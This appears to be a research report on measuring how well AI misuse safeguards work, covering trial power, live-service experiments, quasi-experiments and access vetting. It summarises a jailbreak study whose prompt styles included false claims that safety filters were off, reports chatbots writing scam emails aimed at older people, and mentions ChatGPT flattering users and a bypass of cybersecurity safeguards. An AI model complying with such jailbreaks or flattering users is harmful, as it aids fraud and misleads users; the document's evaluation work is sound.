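| 40% | 20% | about 80 | about 240 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 | about 600 |
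| 10% | 5% | about 430 | about 1,300 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 | about 6,900 |

Most trials so far have been much smaller. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The next table compares the misuse trials described above.

| Trial | People per group | What the groups used |
|---|---|---|
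| Anthropic, 2024 | About 10, if the groups were equal | Apparently internet only, Claude 3 with safeguards, and Claude 3 without |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 | Internet only, or with Claude without safeguards |
| Gupta and colleagues | 35 to 49 in each field | Internet only, a pre-release model, or first one and then the other |
| Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 | Internet only, or with models without safety classifiers |
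| Zhang and colleagues | 57 in total, some in both conditions | Internet only, or with several safeguarded models |

With 77 people per group, a trial would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rate they observed without AI, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger pilot study might have revealed this before the trial began.

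A trial needs even more people to show that a safeguarded model gives no meaningful help. Suppose 5% of people succeed whether they use the internet or the safeguarded model, and a developer wants to rule out an advantage of 2 percentage points or more. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the developer would need about 1,500 people in each of the two groups. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore provides little evidence that the model gives no meaningful help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to make clear what a trial did and did not have the power to show.

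Laboratory trials of this size would be very expensive. If 1,300 people each had the 156 hours that Hong and colleagues offered, they would spend about 200,000 hours in total. Researchers need fewer people if they score partial progress or set each person several tasks, because these methods can detect smaller effects. But partial progress is a proxy outcome. Someone who gets further with AI and still fails has not done any harm, though they might have succeeded with more time.

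### Problems in running the trials

Many of the problems that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues would also affect a trial of safeguards, sometimes in a different way.

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals as stand-ins. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives, but reading it does not make someone as determined as a real attacker. In a safeguard trial, stand-ins may give up after a few refusals, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Practitioners suggest designing incentives to approximate real motives, and reweighting the results if the sample differs from the population of interest. One practitioner also recommended studying real users during phased rollouts, which can serve as natural experiments. Researchers can account for differences in AI skill by training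 everyone beforehand or randomising separately within each level of experience.

Any one trial covers only a narrow range of routes. The practitioners' main remedy is a shared library of tasks that many organisations would contribute to, so that no single team has to build them all. Before a trial, one interviewee would ask experts and decision-makers how well a task represents the real threat and what each possible result would mean. This would make it harder to dismiss the task as unrealistic after seeing an unwelcome result.

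Developers can also change a model or its filters during a trial. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study described seeing many more refusals from what was nominally the same model after an update that the team could not reverse. Such changes make it unclear which version an uplift trial's result applies to, and in a safeguard trial they can alter the safeguard being tested. Practitioners want developers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a study and to label every version of the model and its settings. Hong and colleagues knew when their models changed, but because they added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, their result still describes a changing set of models.

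Participants in the internet-only group may use AI anyway, because anyone can open a chatbot at home and search engines now include AI answers. This is harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Suppose the true success rates are 10% with AI and 5% without it. If a fifth of the internet-only group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, the internet-only group's rate would rise to 6%, and the trial would need about 720 people per group instead of 430 to detect the difference.

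Practitioners suggest blocking AI on the devices and networks participants use, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so people can admit to breaking the rules. Hong and colleagues used blocked devices and separate rooms, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported using AI. Paying participants for success makes them try harder, as an offender would, but also gives the internet group a reason to cheat.

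In an uplift trial, participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Practitioners recommend hiding each participant's group from the people who grade and analyse the results, which reduces bias in the grading but not in the participants' behaviour. A safeguard trial could also reduce bias in behaviour, because both AI groups would use a chatbot that looks the same and researchers need not tell them which version they have. Some participants would guess after a refusal, but both groups would start with the same expectations.

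Secrecy makes published results hard to interpret. One practitioner complained that developers' reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or drew up a detailed plan. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Practitioners propose that advisory boards judge which details are dangerous, and that a restricted group of readers receive fuller reports. Hong and colleagues had such a board, with experts in virology, biosecurity and national security, and it authorised them to publish.

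## Randomised field experiments on live services

In an uplift trial, researchers give participants their aims, whereas users of a live service have their own. The company that runs the service can apply a safeguard to a random set of accounts and compare how real users behave with and without it.

### Four tests a provider could run

The table describes four possible tests. Contamination means that one group's safeguard affects the other group, or that people move between the groups.

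| Test | Unit randomised | Outcome | Likely contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or no warning after a suspicious request | Account | Share of accounts that make another harmful request within 30 days | Users post screenshots of the warning; one person has accounts in both groups |
| Stricter or looser filter threshold | Account, or a whole organisation for business customers | Harmful answers that reach users | Offenders open accounts until they find a looser one |
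| Identity check at sign-up or after 30 days | Person starting to sign up | Confirmed misuse in the first 30 days | Offenders abandon the check and sign up again in the other group |
| Human review or automatic action on a flag | Flagged account | Repeat misuse, delay before action and successful appeals | The provider uses reviewers' decisions to retrain the automatic system |

The first two tests should randomise accounts rather than single requests. If each request had an even chance of being checked against the stricter threshold, a user whose request was blocked could resend it and might well get through. The provider then could not tell how either threshold affects a user over time.

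The outcome must also mean the same thing in both groups, so the provider cannot use the number of blocked requests. It could instead score every answer with a separate classifier that blocks nothing, then have reviewers read the highest-scoring answers without knowing which group each came from.

Contamination can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose each group contains 100 offenders and an identity check stops 40 of those who meet it. If 20 of the 40 sign up again and are assigned to the group without the check, the provider will record 60 offenders in one group and 120 in the other, and conclude that the check halves misuse. If every account had the check, those 20 could not have avoided it by signing up again, so the true reduction is 40%. Information that spreads between groups can make a safeguard look worse than it is. If warned users post screenshots of the warning, people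 in the other group may become more careful too, and the measured difference will shrink.

A provider can limit movement between groups by assigning accounts that share a device or payment card to the same group, but careful offenders will avoid reusing either across accounts. Randomising whole regions would also slow the spread of information, but would leave far fewer independent units to compare.

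### What AI companies have published

No AI company appears to have published a randomised test of a misuse safeguard on its live service in 2025 or 2026. Some may run such tests privately, because they already have the means. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a promising new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and usage. In April 2025, users in one of these tests liked an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI had no measure that tracked flattery closely. It began releasing the update and started withdrawing it four days later. A randomised test of a misuse safeguard would be equally unhelpful if the provider measured only user satisfaction.

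Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and it removes the filters after a period with few or no violations. The company could test this safeguard by randomising how long the filters stay on and comparing how often users in each group break the rules again.

The closest published studies address other questions. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial of how ChatGPT use affects wellbeing. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a two-week field study with 45 participants of warnings during chatbot use, but these warnings protect users from risky answers, not other people from the users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate for live traffic, which measures how often the safeguard acts but not what people do after a refusal.

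Other online services have published more. Roblox (2026), a gaming platform, reports that in experiments in 2025, notifications and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. The company reports only the combined effect of the two interventions, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Effects on starting, continuing and repeating

A safeguard may stop people from starting to misuse a service, end misuse already under way, or make people less likely to misuse it again. Experiments on people attempting online abuse show that a safeguard can have one of these effects without the others.

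The clearest evidence on starting misuse comes from decoy websites. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues set up a men's fitness site in Australia for *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022). The site carried an advert for a fake site offering free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Between August 2019 and March 2020, 528 people clicked on the advert. The researchers randomly sent them straight to the fake site's landing page or showed them a warning first. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, either in text alone or with an animation of a man being arrested. Without a warning, 60% clicked to enter the site, compared with 43% after the text-only warning and 38% after the warning with the animation.

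The team's earlier trial gave a similar result. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* reports that 419 people tried to visit a decoy site advertising "barely legal" pornography. Of those who saw no warning, 27% turned back, compared with 38% to 52% of the others, depending on which of four warnings they saw. The most effective warnings mentioned that police can trace computers or that the material may be illegal.

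The image-sharing trial also shows why researchers should count everyone they randomise. Of the people who reached the landing page, 64% of those without a warning clicked to enter, compared with 78% of those who had seen the text and 80% of those who had seen the animation. The rates were higher in the warned groups because the warnings had already turned away many of the less determined visitors. A researcher who counted only the people who reached the page could wrongly conclude that warnings encourage people to enter. A provider would make the same mistake if it tested an identity check by comparing only users who completed the sign-up.

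The uneven group sizes call for some caution. The group without a warning had 102 people, the text group 177 and the animation group 249. If each person had been equally likely to join any of the three groups, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a trillion trials. Prichard and colleagues explain that their randomisation algorithm does not guarantee equal groups, but that cannot account for so large a gap. The algorithm may have assigned people with unequal probabilities, which would not bias the result, or the removal of repeat visits and automated traffic may have affected the groups differently, which could. Any provider can check group sizes in this way before looking at outcomes.

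CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes these warnings as "Effective". But the trials measured whether people clicked to enter, not whether they uploaded or viewed anything illegal. Someone who turned back could also have gone to a real site that showed no warning.

A warning that comes after an offence has begun may work differently. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, connected computers to the internet for intruders to attack. Only some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in. The researchers recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in a first experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in a second. The banner shortened intrusions, including repeat ones, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of repeat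 intrusions. A study that only counted intrusions would therefore have missed its effect. For repeat intrusions, the effect was weaker on computers with fast connections, perhaps because these were more useful to the intruders.

A much larger experiment found an effect on repeat behaviour. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico randomised 219,052 Twitter users over six weeks. Users joined the experiment when they first tried to post a reply that an algorithm scored as offensive. Half saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply, and could post, edit or delete it. They saw the prompt again whenever they tried to post another such reply, up to twice a day.

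Users in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts do not seem to have driven people away from conversations. Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. The prompts also affected later behaviour, with 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group writing a second offensive reply and 12.9% fewer writing five or more.

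Some of this reduction may come from evasion. Katsaros and colleagues used the same algorithm to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies. When they read a sample of 100 edited replies, 60% were as offensive as before, and in 18% the user had disguised a swear word with asterisks or other substitutions. If the algorithm missed some of these disguised words, it would have recorded an improvement where there was none. People also became more likely to post their replies unchanged as they saw more prompts.

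Penalties can also reduce repeat violations. Gleason, Leavitt and Daly (2025) compared one-hour with one-day suspensions for a first violation on Roblox, and one-day with three-day suspensions for a second, according to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*. Longer suspensions reduced reoffending more, and the effect weakened over time but lasted at least three weeks. An AI provider that copied this design should start counting new violations when each suspension ends. Otherwise, a longer suspension could appear to work because the user had fewer days to offend.

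These studies of repetition depended on recognising returning users. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, could not do this on Ahmia, a dark-web search engine whose users are anonymous. The engine blocks searches for child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to a self-help programme. On seven days it displayed nine versions of the warning at random, 162,873 times in total. The eight versions that were written to persuade users to seek help all drew more clicks on help links than the neutral version. The most effective, which stressed the harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76%.

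The researchers also compared the 70 days before the new warnings with the 70 days after. The share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.73% to 15.67%. But even the neutral version reached 12.17% on the random days, so the new page layout probably produced part of the rise. The proportion of searches that triggered a warning did not clearly change. The odds ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.13, which is compatible with anything from a 25% fall in the odds to a 13% rise. In a survey for Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), three in four of the searchers who had seen a warning said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. Reflection alone may not reduce searching, and the survey had no record of individual searches to check their answers against.

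The size of these effects is a poor guide to how well an AI safeguard would work against planned crimes such as fraud, because many Twitter users were probably posting in anger and a pause could change their minds.

### From a chatbot's answer to a victim

All of these experiments observed the person attempting abuse. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) also studied the people targeted. They tested chatbots' safeguards, then sent AI-written scam emails to older people who had volunteered for a study.

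They first wrote 40 prompts requesting scam messages aimed at older people, in four styles: direct requests, requests supposedly from a researcher, requests that left out the criminal purpose, and requests with a claim that the safety filters were off. They sent each prompt to six models and had another model judge the 240 replies. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, complied with at least 70% of the prompts in at least one style.

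The researchers then recruited 108 volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California. The volunteers had agreed to a behavioural study on emails, and each received one to three AI-written messages. Of the 268 emails, 12 led to a click on the link, which opened a page explaining the study. Each click came from a different volunteer, so 11% of the volunteers clicked.

Tracking how recipients respond to the emails shows that a jailbroken answer can be good enough to deceive someone, which a judge could only guess from reading it. Clicks still do not measure money lost, because a scammer has to persuade the victim to do more than click. Heiding and Lermen point out that volunteers who knew they were in an email study may have been more careful than usual, so the 11% could be too low.

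The study had no comparison group, so the 11% does not measure how much harm better safeguards would prevent. Stopping every chatbot from writing scams might have spared nobody if emails written by people had also fooled 11%, but might have prevented most of the harm if such emails had fooled 2%. The relevant comparison is with whatever a scammer would send after a refusal, which could be their own draft, an old template or another chatbot's work.

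The results by model can't fill this gap. Meta's models wrote 91 of the emails and got eight clicks, while GPT wrote 33 and got none. This difference could be due to chance, and the researchers do not report assigning emails to recipients at random.

A fuller study would randomly assign each volunteer to receive an email written either by an unrestricted model or by a person whom a safeguarded model had refused to help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the click rate from 11% to 5.5%, it would need about 390 people in each group, whereas Heiding and Lermen had 108 in total.

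### When misuse is too rare to count

Live services have far more users than any laboratory study, but serious misuse may be so rare that even they are too small. When an outcome is rare, the usual power formula for comparing two groups becomes very simple. If p is the share of accounts that commit the misuse without the safeguard, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a halving needs about

n = 47 ÷ p

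accounts in each group.

| Misuse without the safeguard | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 accounts | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | about 4.7 billion |

A large chatbot service could run the test in the second row. The test in the last row would need two groups that together contain more accounts than there are people in the world.

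In every row, the test needs about 47 cases of misuse in the group without the safeguard and about 24 in the group with it. The number of accounts matters only because it determines how long the provider must wait for those cases. If the provider detects only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many accounts, or 4.7 million per group in the second row. The detection rate must also be the same in both groups.

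Halving misuse is an optimistic target. If 1 in 10,000 accounts misused a service and a safeguard reduced that by 6.4%, as on Twitter, the provider would need about 37 million accounts per group to detect the reduction.

An experiment can be smaller if it enrols only suspicious accounts, as Twitter did when it enrolled people the first time they wrote an offensive reply. If 1% of accounts trigger a flag and all the misuse comes from them, a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 across all accounts is 1 in 100 among flagged accounts. The provider needs only 4,700 flagged accounts per group. It still has to monitor about 940,000 accounts to find enough for both groups, so it saves no time, but it leaves 99% of its users out of the experiment. This method works only for safeguards that act after a flag, and it misses offenders who never trigger one.

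A provider can also finish an experiment sooner by counting a more common proxy, such as attempts to get harmful help, but that proxy is less closely linked to harm.

### The ethics of leaving some accounts less protected

A provider that withholds a safeguard from some accounts may allow harm that it could have prevented. The victims will often be outsiders, such as people who receive scam emails, who never accepted the provider's terms and cannot opt out of the experiment. If a safeguard halves misuse, a test just large enough to detect this would allow about 24 more cases of misuse than giving the safeguard to both groups.

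This objection assumes that the safeguard works. Doctors could similarly have objected to giving heart patients a placebo in the CAST trial, where the drugs turned out to be killing people. An untested filter could also do harm, by obstructing people who defend computer systems or driving users to a model with no restrictions. Supporters of randomisation propose testing only additions whose value is uncertain, while every account keeps the protection that the provider already has good reason to trust. Ó Ciardha and colleagues did this on Ahmia, where every version of the warning came with a blocked search and a link to help.

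People can disagree about how uncertain a safeguard's value must be to justify a randomised experiment. An identity check will probably deter at least a few offenders, and a provider that doesn't want to pay for the check has a reason to exaggerate its doubts. Someone outside the company should therefore judge whether the uncertainty is real.

If a provider cannot introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, it can randomise the order in which accounts receive it. Human review, for example, may have to be introduced gradually because it takes time to hire and train reviewers. Randomising the order does not reduce the total amount of protection, and it gives a better comparison than a rollout by country or customer type. But the comparison ends when the last accounts receive the safeguard, so the provider may not learn whether the effect fades, as the response to Twitter's prompts did.

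The provider can also set stopping rules before the test begins, so that it ends early if one group is clearly doing worse. Each look at the results is another chance of a false alarm. Five looks at the usual 5% significance level give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, so each look needs a stricter standard. Stopping rules also work only for harm that the provider knows about. A fraud victim may take weeks to report a loss, and the test would continue in the meantime.

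For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a provider should keep its full safeguards on every account. Excluding these categories from field experiments means losing almost no knowledge, because an experiment would need dozens of cases of misuse to support a conclusion, and even one would be intolerable. Providers can test these safeguards with red teaming and labelled requests without exposing the public.

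Consent is harder to arrange, because people who know they are being observed may behave differently. Prichard and colleagues observed visitors without telling them. A university ethics committee approved this, and the researchers justified it by the public benefit and the low risk of distress. They advertised only to adults and used non-pornographic photographs of adult models. Twitter relied on a review by its own privacy, policy, legal and research departments, which is weaker protection because the company was judging its own experiment.

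An AI provider can't tell users which accounts have the weaker safeguard, since offenders would look for them. But it could announce that it runs such tests, have an independent ethics board approve each plan in advance, and publish the results whether or not the safeguard worked.

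## Studies that use natural variation in access

Access to a tool often changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as a police raid, a government order or a shortage of computing power. Researchers can study misuse around such a change without leaving any account less protected for an experiment. Such a study is a quasi-experiment because the researcher did not randomise the change. Researchers must estimate the misuse that would have occurred without the change, and the four common designs differ in how they do this.

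| Design | Stand-in | Key assumption | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | The earlier trend, extended past the change | Nothing else altered misuse at the same time | Test dates on which nothing happened |
| Difference-in-differences | The change in an unaffected group | Both groups would have changed by the same amount | Compare the groups' trends over earlier periods |
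| Synthetic control | A weighted mix of unaffected groups | A mix that tracked the affected group before the change would have gone on tracking it | Repeat the analysis on each unaffected group |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just on the other side of a cut-off | Cases on the two sides are alike except for the treatment | Look for bunching at the cut-off, and for differences that existed before the treatment |

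A failed check can discredit a study, but a passed one cannot prove the assumption.

### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. When police close a booter, its customers can look for another tool, much as a user can after an AI company closes their account.

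Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used interrupted time series to study police action between 2014 and 2019. Their main data came from decoy servers, which recorded the victims whenever attackers tried to use them. They modelled the trend and seasonal pattern in weekly attacks, then estimated how far attacks departed from it after each event. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter market in October 2016. An FBI operation in December 2018, with three arrests and 15 seized web addresses, cut attacks by a third for at least ten weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

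The HackForums result illustrates the main weakness of the design. Police had arrested alleged booter operators in the weeks before the market closed, and an international operation against booter customers led to 34 arrests in early December 2016, within the 13 weeks. The closure may therefore not account for the whole effect.

The duration of the 2018 effect is also uncertain. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (*DDoS Hide & Seek*, 2019) examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary reduction. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025) estimated that recovery took about six weeks, although their team includes all four researchers who had earlier reported at least ten weeks.

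Vu and colleagues studied a larger campaign. On 14 December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. They seized 13 more addresses on 5 May 2023. The researchers compared four sources of attack data because each covers only some kinds of attack. The table converts their model's estimates into percentages and includes Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

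| Source of attack counts | First wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021, no takedown | Second wave, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy servers) | −39% | −37% | +27%, not significant |
| AmpPot (decoy servers) | −43% | +24%, not significant | −33%, not significant |
| Netscout (a network security company), attacks of the type booters favour | −16% | −18% | +3%, not significant |
| Booters' own published totals | −13% | −9%, not significant | 0%, not significant |

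The first wave coincided with a fall in attacks in all four sources, but the fall lasted six weeks at most. In two of the sources, attacks fell by about as much at Christmas 2021. The data cover only two Christmases, too few to establish what is normal for that time of year, and Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper bound that includes the effects of other events. They also chose the length of each effect partly by testing which start and end dates fitted the data best, which tends to make an effect look clearer than it is. Fixing the dates in advance would avoid this.

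The evidence that the second wave did little varies in strength by source. The Hopscotch estimate is consistent with anything from a 27% fall to a 121% rise, so it doesn't rule out a useful effect. Netscout's figures and the booters' own totals vary less, and both make a fall of much more than 10% unlikely.

Closing the sites reduced their traffic much more than it reduced attacks. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still recovered, as small new booters appeared. Counting only visits to the seized booters would have made the closures look like a lasting success.

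### Difference-in-differences

An interrupted time series cannot separate a safeguard's effect from that of another event in the same week. Comparing the results with those of a group that did not get the safeguard helps if the other event affects both groups equally. For example, an AI company might introduce an identity check in country A but not country B, while an outside body counts AI-assisted frauds in both.

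| Frauds per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (identity check) | 500 | 450 | −50 |
| Country B (no check) | 400 | 480 | +80 |

The estimated effect is the change in A minus the change in B:

effect = (450 − 500) − (480 − 400) = −130.

If A had followed B's trend, it would have had 580 frauds, so the check appears to have prevented 130 of them, or 22%. A simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a fall of only 50.

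The answer depends on what "the same trend" means. Frauds in B rose by 80, which was an increase of 20%. If frauds in A would also have risen by 20%, they would have reached 600, and the identity check prevented 150 of them, or 25%. A researcher should choose between the absolute and the percentage version before seeing the result, preferably picking the one that fit the earlier months better. The researcher can also repeat the calculation as if the company had introduced the identity check six months earlier. If this also shows an effect, frauds in the two countries were already following different trends.

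The estimate would be too high if the check led offenders to move from country A to country B. If 40 of B's 80 extra frauds came from these offenders, the two countries would have had 980 frauds in total without the check, rather than 930. The check would then have prevented 50 frauds, not the estimated 130.

A British police campaign is an example of this design. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that the attacks are illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and attacks on UK targets stayed level for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. The adverts reached buyers in the UK, but the data cover victims there, so the comparison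 assumes that British customers mostly attack British targets. Vu and colleagues also report that police tried similar adverts in other European countries, and that Moneva and Leukfeldt compared the countries using difference-in-differences and found mixed short-term effects.

### Synthetic control

When no single country resembles the affected one, a researcher can use a synthetic control study, which compares the affected country with a weighted average of unaffected countries. The researcher chooses weights that add up to 100% and make the average match the affected country's past as closely as possible.

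Suppose country X requires identity checks, and three other countries do not.

| Misuse cases per million accounts | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 50% | 80 | 90 |
| Country Q | 30% | 110 | 120 |
| Country R | 20% | 135 | 150 |
| Weighted mix | | 100 | 111 |
| Country X | | 100 | 84 |

The mix matches X before the change and stands at 111 afterwards, so the estimated effect is 84 − 111 = −27 cases, a 24% reduction. Matching a single period is weak evidence because it is easy to do. A mix that followed X through two years of rises and falls would be far more convincing.

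To judge whether −27 is unusual, the researcher repeats the calculation for each unaffected country as if it had introduced the check. If some of those countries show gaps just as large, the result for X could be chance. With only three comparison countries, X would have the largest gap of the four by chance a quarter of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires 19 comparison countries.

Synthetic control suits a regional block or a national law, where one large unit changes and many others do not. It is as vulnerable to displacement as difference-in-differences, because offenders who leave the affected unit may appear in the comparison units.

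### Facebook's removal threshold

Facebook scores comments by how likely they are to break its rule against violence and incitement. It hides a comment from most readers if the score is above one threshold, and deletes the comment and warns the user if the score is above a higher one. Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are much like those that score just below it, so the threshold creates something close to an experiment.

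*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) is a regression discontinuity study of 412 million comments that adult users in the United States posted in English between June and August 2022. The study used natural variation in moderation, so the researchers did not have to withhold moderation from anyone.

The threshold did not settle every case. Facebook deleted some comments below it, for instance after users reported them, and spared some above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

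effect of deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted.

If crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per user, deletion itself would have prevented 0.12 violations per user. This estimate applies to users whose comments Facebook deleted because of the score.

Among users with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next seven days by 0.12 per user, about half the average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold. Over 28 days, the reduction was 0.19. Both figures count from the day of the deletion, so violations did not rebound later, but most of the reduction seems to have come early. Users with a recent violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, had 0.28 fewer comments hidden or deleted over 28 days.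 Deletion also led users with no recent violations to post about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, but there was no clear difference by the third week.

Deletion also affected people who had not broken the rules. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, it prevented about 0.9 later violations by other participants. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads or from hiding a comment instead of deleting it.

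The study passed the usual checks. Scores did not cluster on either side of the threshold, as they might if users could reword a comment until it scored below it. Users whose comments fell on either side had behaved similarly beforehand, and the results changed little when the limit on how far a comment could be from the threshold was slightly raised or lowered.

The results provide little evidence about comments far from the threshold, such as explicit threats that score near the maximum. Facebook hid most comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study compares deletion with hiding and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. As in the Twitter experiment, users who learned to evade the system would look reformed, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the violations that Facebook acted on.

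An AI provider whose monitor suspends accounts above a certain score could run the same analysis on its own records, comparing later misuse by accounts just above and just below that score. Bunching is a more serious concern here than on Facebook, because someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can reword a request until it goes through, while Facebook's users had no practical way to learn a comment's score before posting it. The provider would also need many accounts near the cut-off, and serious misuse of a chatbot may produce only a handful. The seven-day analysis of first-time offenders on Facebook included 162,149 people.

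### Users who pass vetting

AI companies already vary access to their most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Claude Mythos 5.1. A low misuse rate among these partners would mostly reflect how Anthropic selected them, as it would for members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme.

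Suppose 1 in 10,000 approved applicants to an access programme misuses a model, compared with 20 in 10,000 rejected applicants, and each group's rate would be the same whichever model it used. Vetting would then appear to cut misuse by 95%, even though access made no difference to anyone's behaviour. Bias can also make approved users look worse than ordinary users. For example, approved security testers write attack code as part of their job, and a monitor may flag this legitimate work as misuse.

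Selection for access to one model can also affect who gets the next. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to organisations that already had its predecessor, Mythos Preview. These included Apple, a member of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted partners. Mythos 5 users therefore differed from the public in experience as well as trustworthiness.

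Organisations that Anthropic has approved for Glasswing but not yet admitted are a fairer comparison group. Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries on 2 June 2026, according to an announcement from its website that Robelk reproduces in *Fable 5 is gone from model lists*. If they joined over several months, a researcher could compare how each organisation changed on joining with how those still waiting changed over the same period.

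That would measure how fuller access affects people the company trusts. But vetting is meant to keep out people it doesn't trust, and the waiting list contains few of them. If reviewers scored applications and admitted everyone above a pass mark, comparing applicants just above and just below the mark would come closer to measuring the effect on people the company doesn't trust, because it would include people who were refused. It would still cover only borderline applicants, so it would miss criminals who never applied and any whose convincing false identities earned them scores well above the mark.

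### Phased rollouts

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed for their RAND study called phased rollouts an underused source of comparison. Companies often stagger their releases anyway, so working with academics to plan the order would take little extra effort. The practitioner was discussing studies of how much AI helps people, but the same method would work for testing a safeguard or restriction.

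Comparing people who get access earlier with people who get it later is fair when practical limits decide the order. Paskov and colleagues give server capacity, the order of release across countries and user tiers as examples. Tiers are the least convincing for studying misuse, because users choose and pay for them. For example, according to *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans from 20 July 2026, while Pro and Team Standard customers had to buy usage credits. A researcher could compare how misuse changed in the two groups. But someone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could upgrade, and Anthropic gave Pro and Team Standard customers a one-time $100 credit, which changed the comparison group's access too.

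When a company releases a model in phases, starting with its most trusted customers, researchers cannot fairly compare the early and late groups because they differ in trustworthiness, the trait that matters most. A researcher who wants to use the rollout therefore needs a record of why each group got access when it did. The company can avoid the problem by randomising the order among equally suitable groups.

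### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order abruptly cut off access to a leading AI model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers had described a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to The Tech Portal, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

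Fable had been available for only three days, so its own misuse records cover too short a period to establish the prior trend that an interrupted time series needs. A researcher would have to use a broader series that began long before the launch, such as all recorded computer intrusions. The timing otherwise looks well suited to this design, because offenders could hardly have prepared for it.

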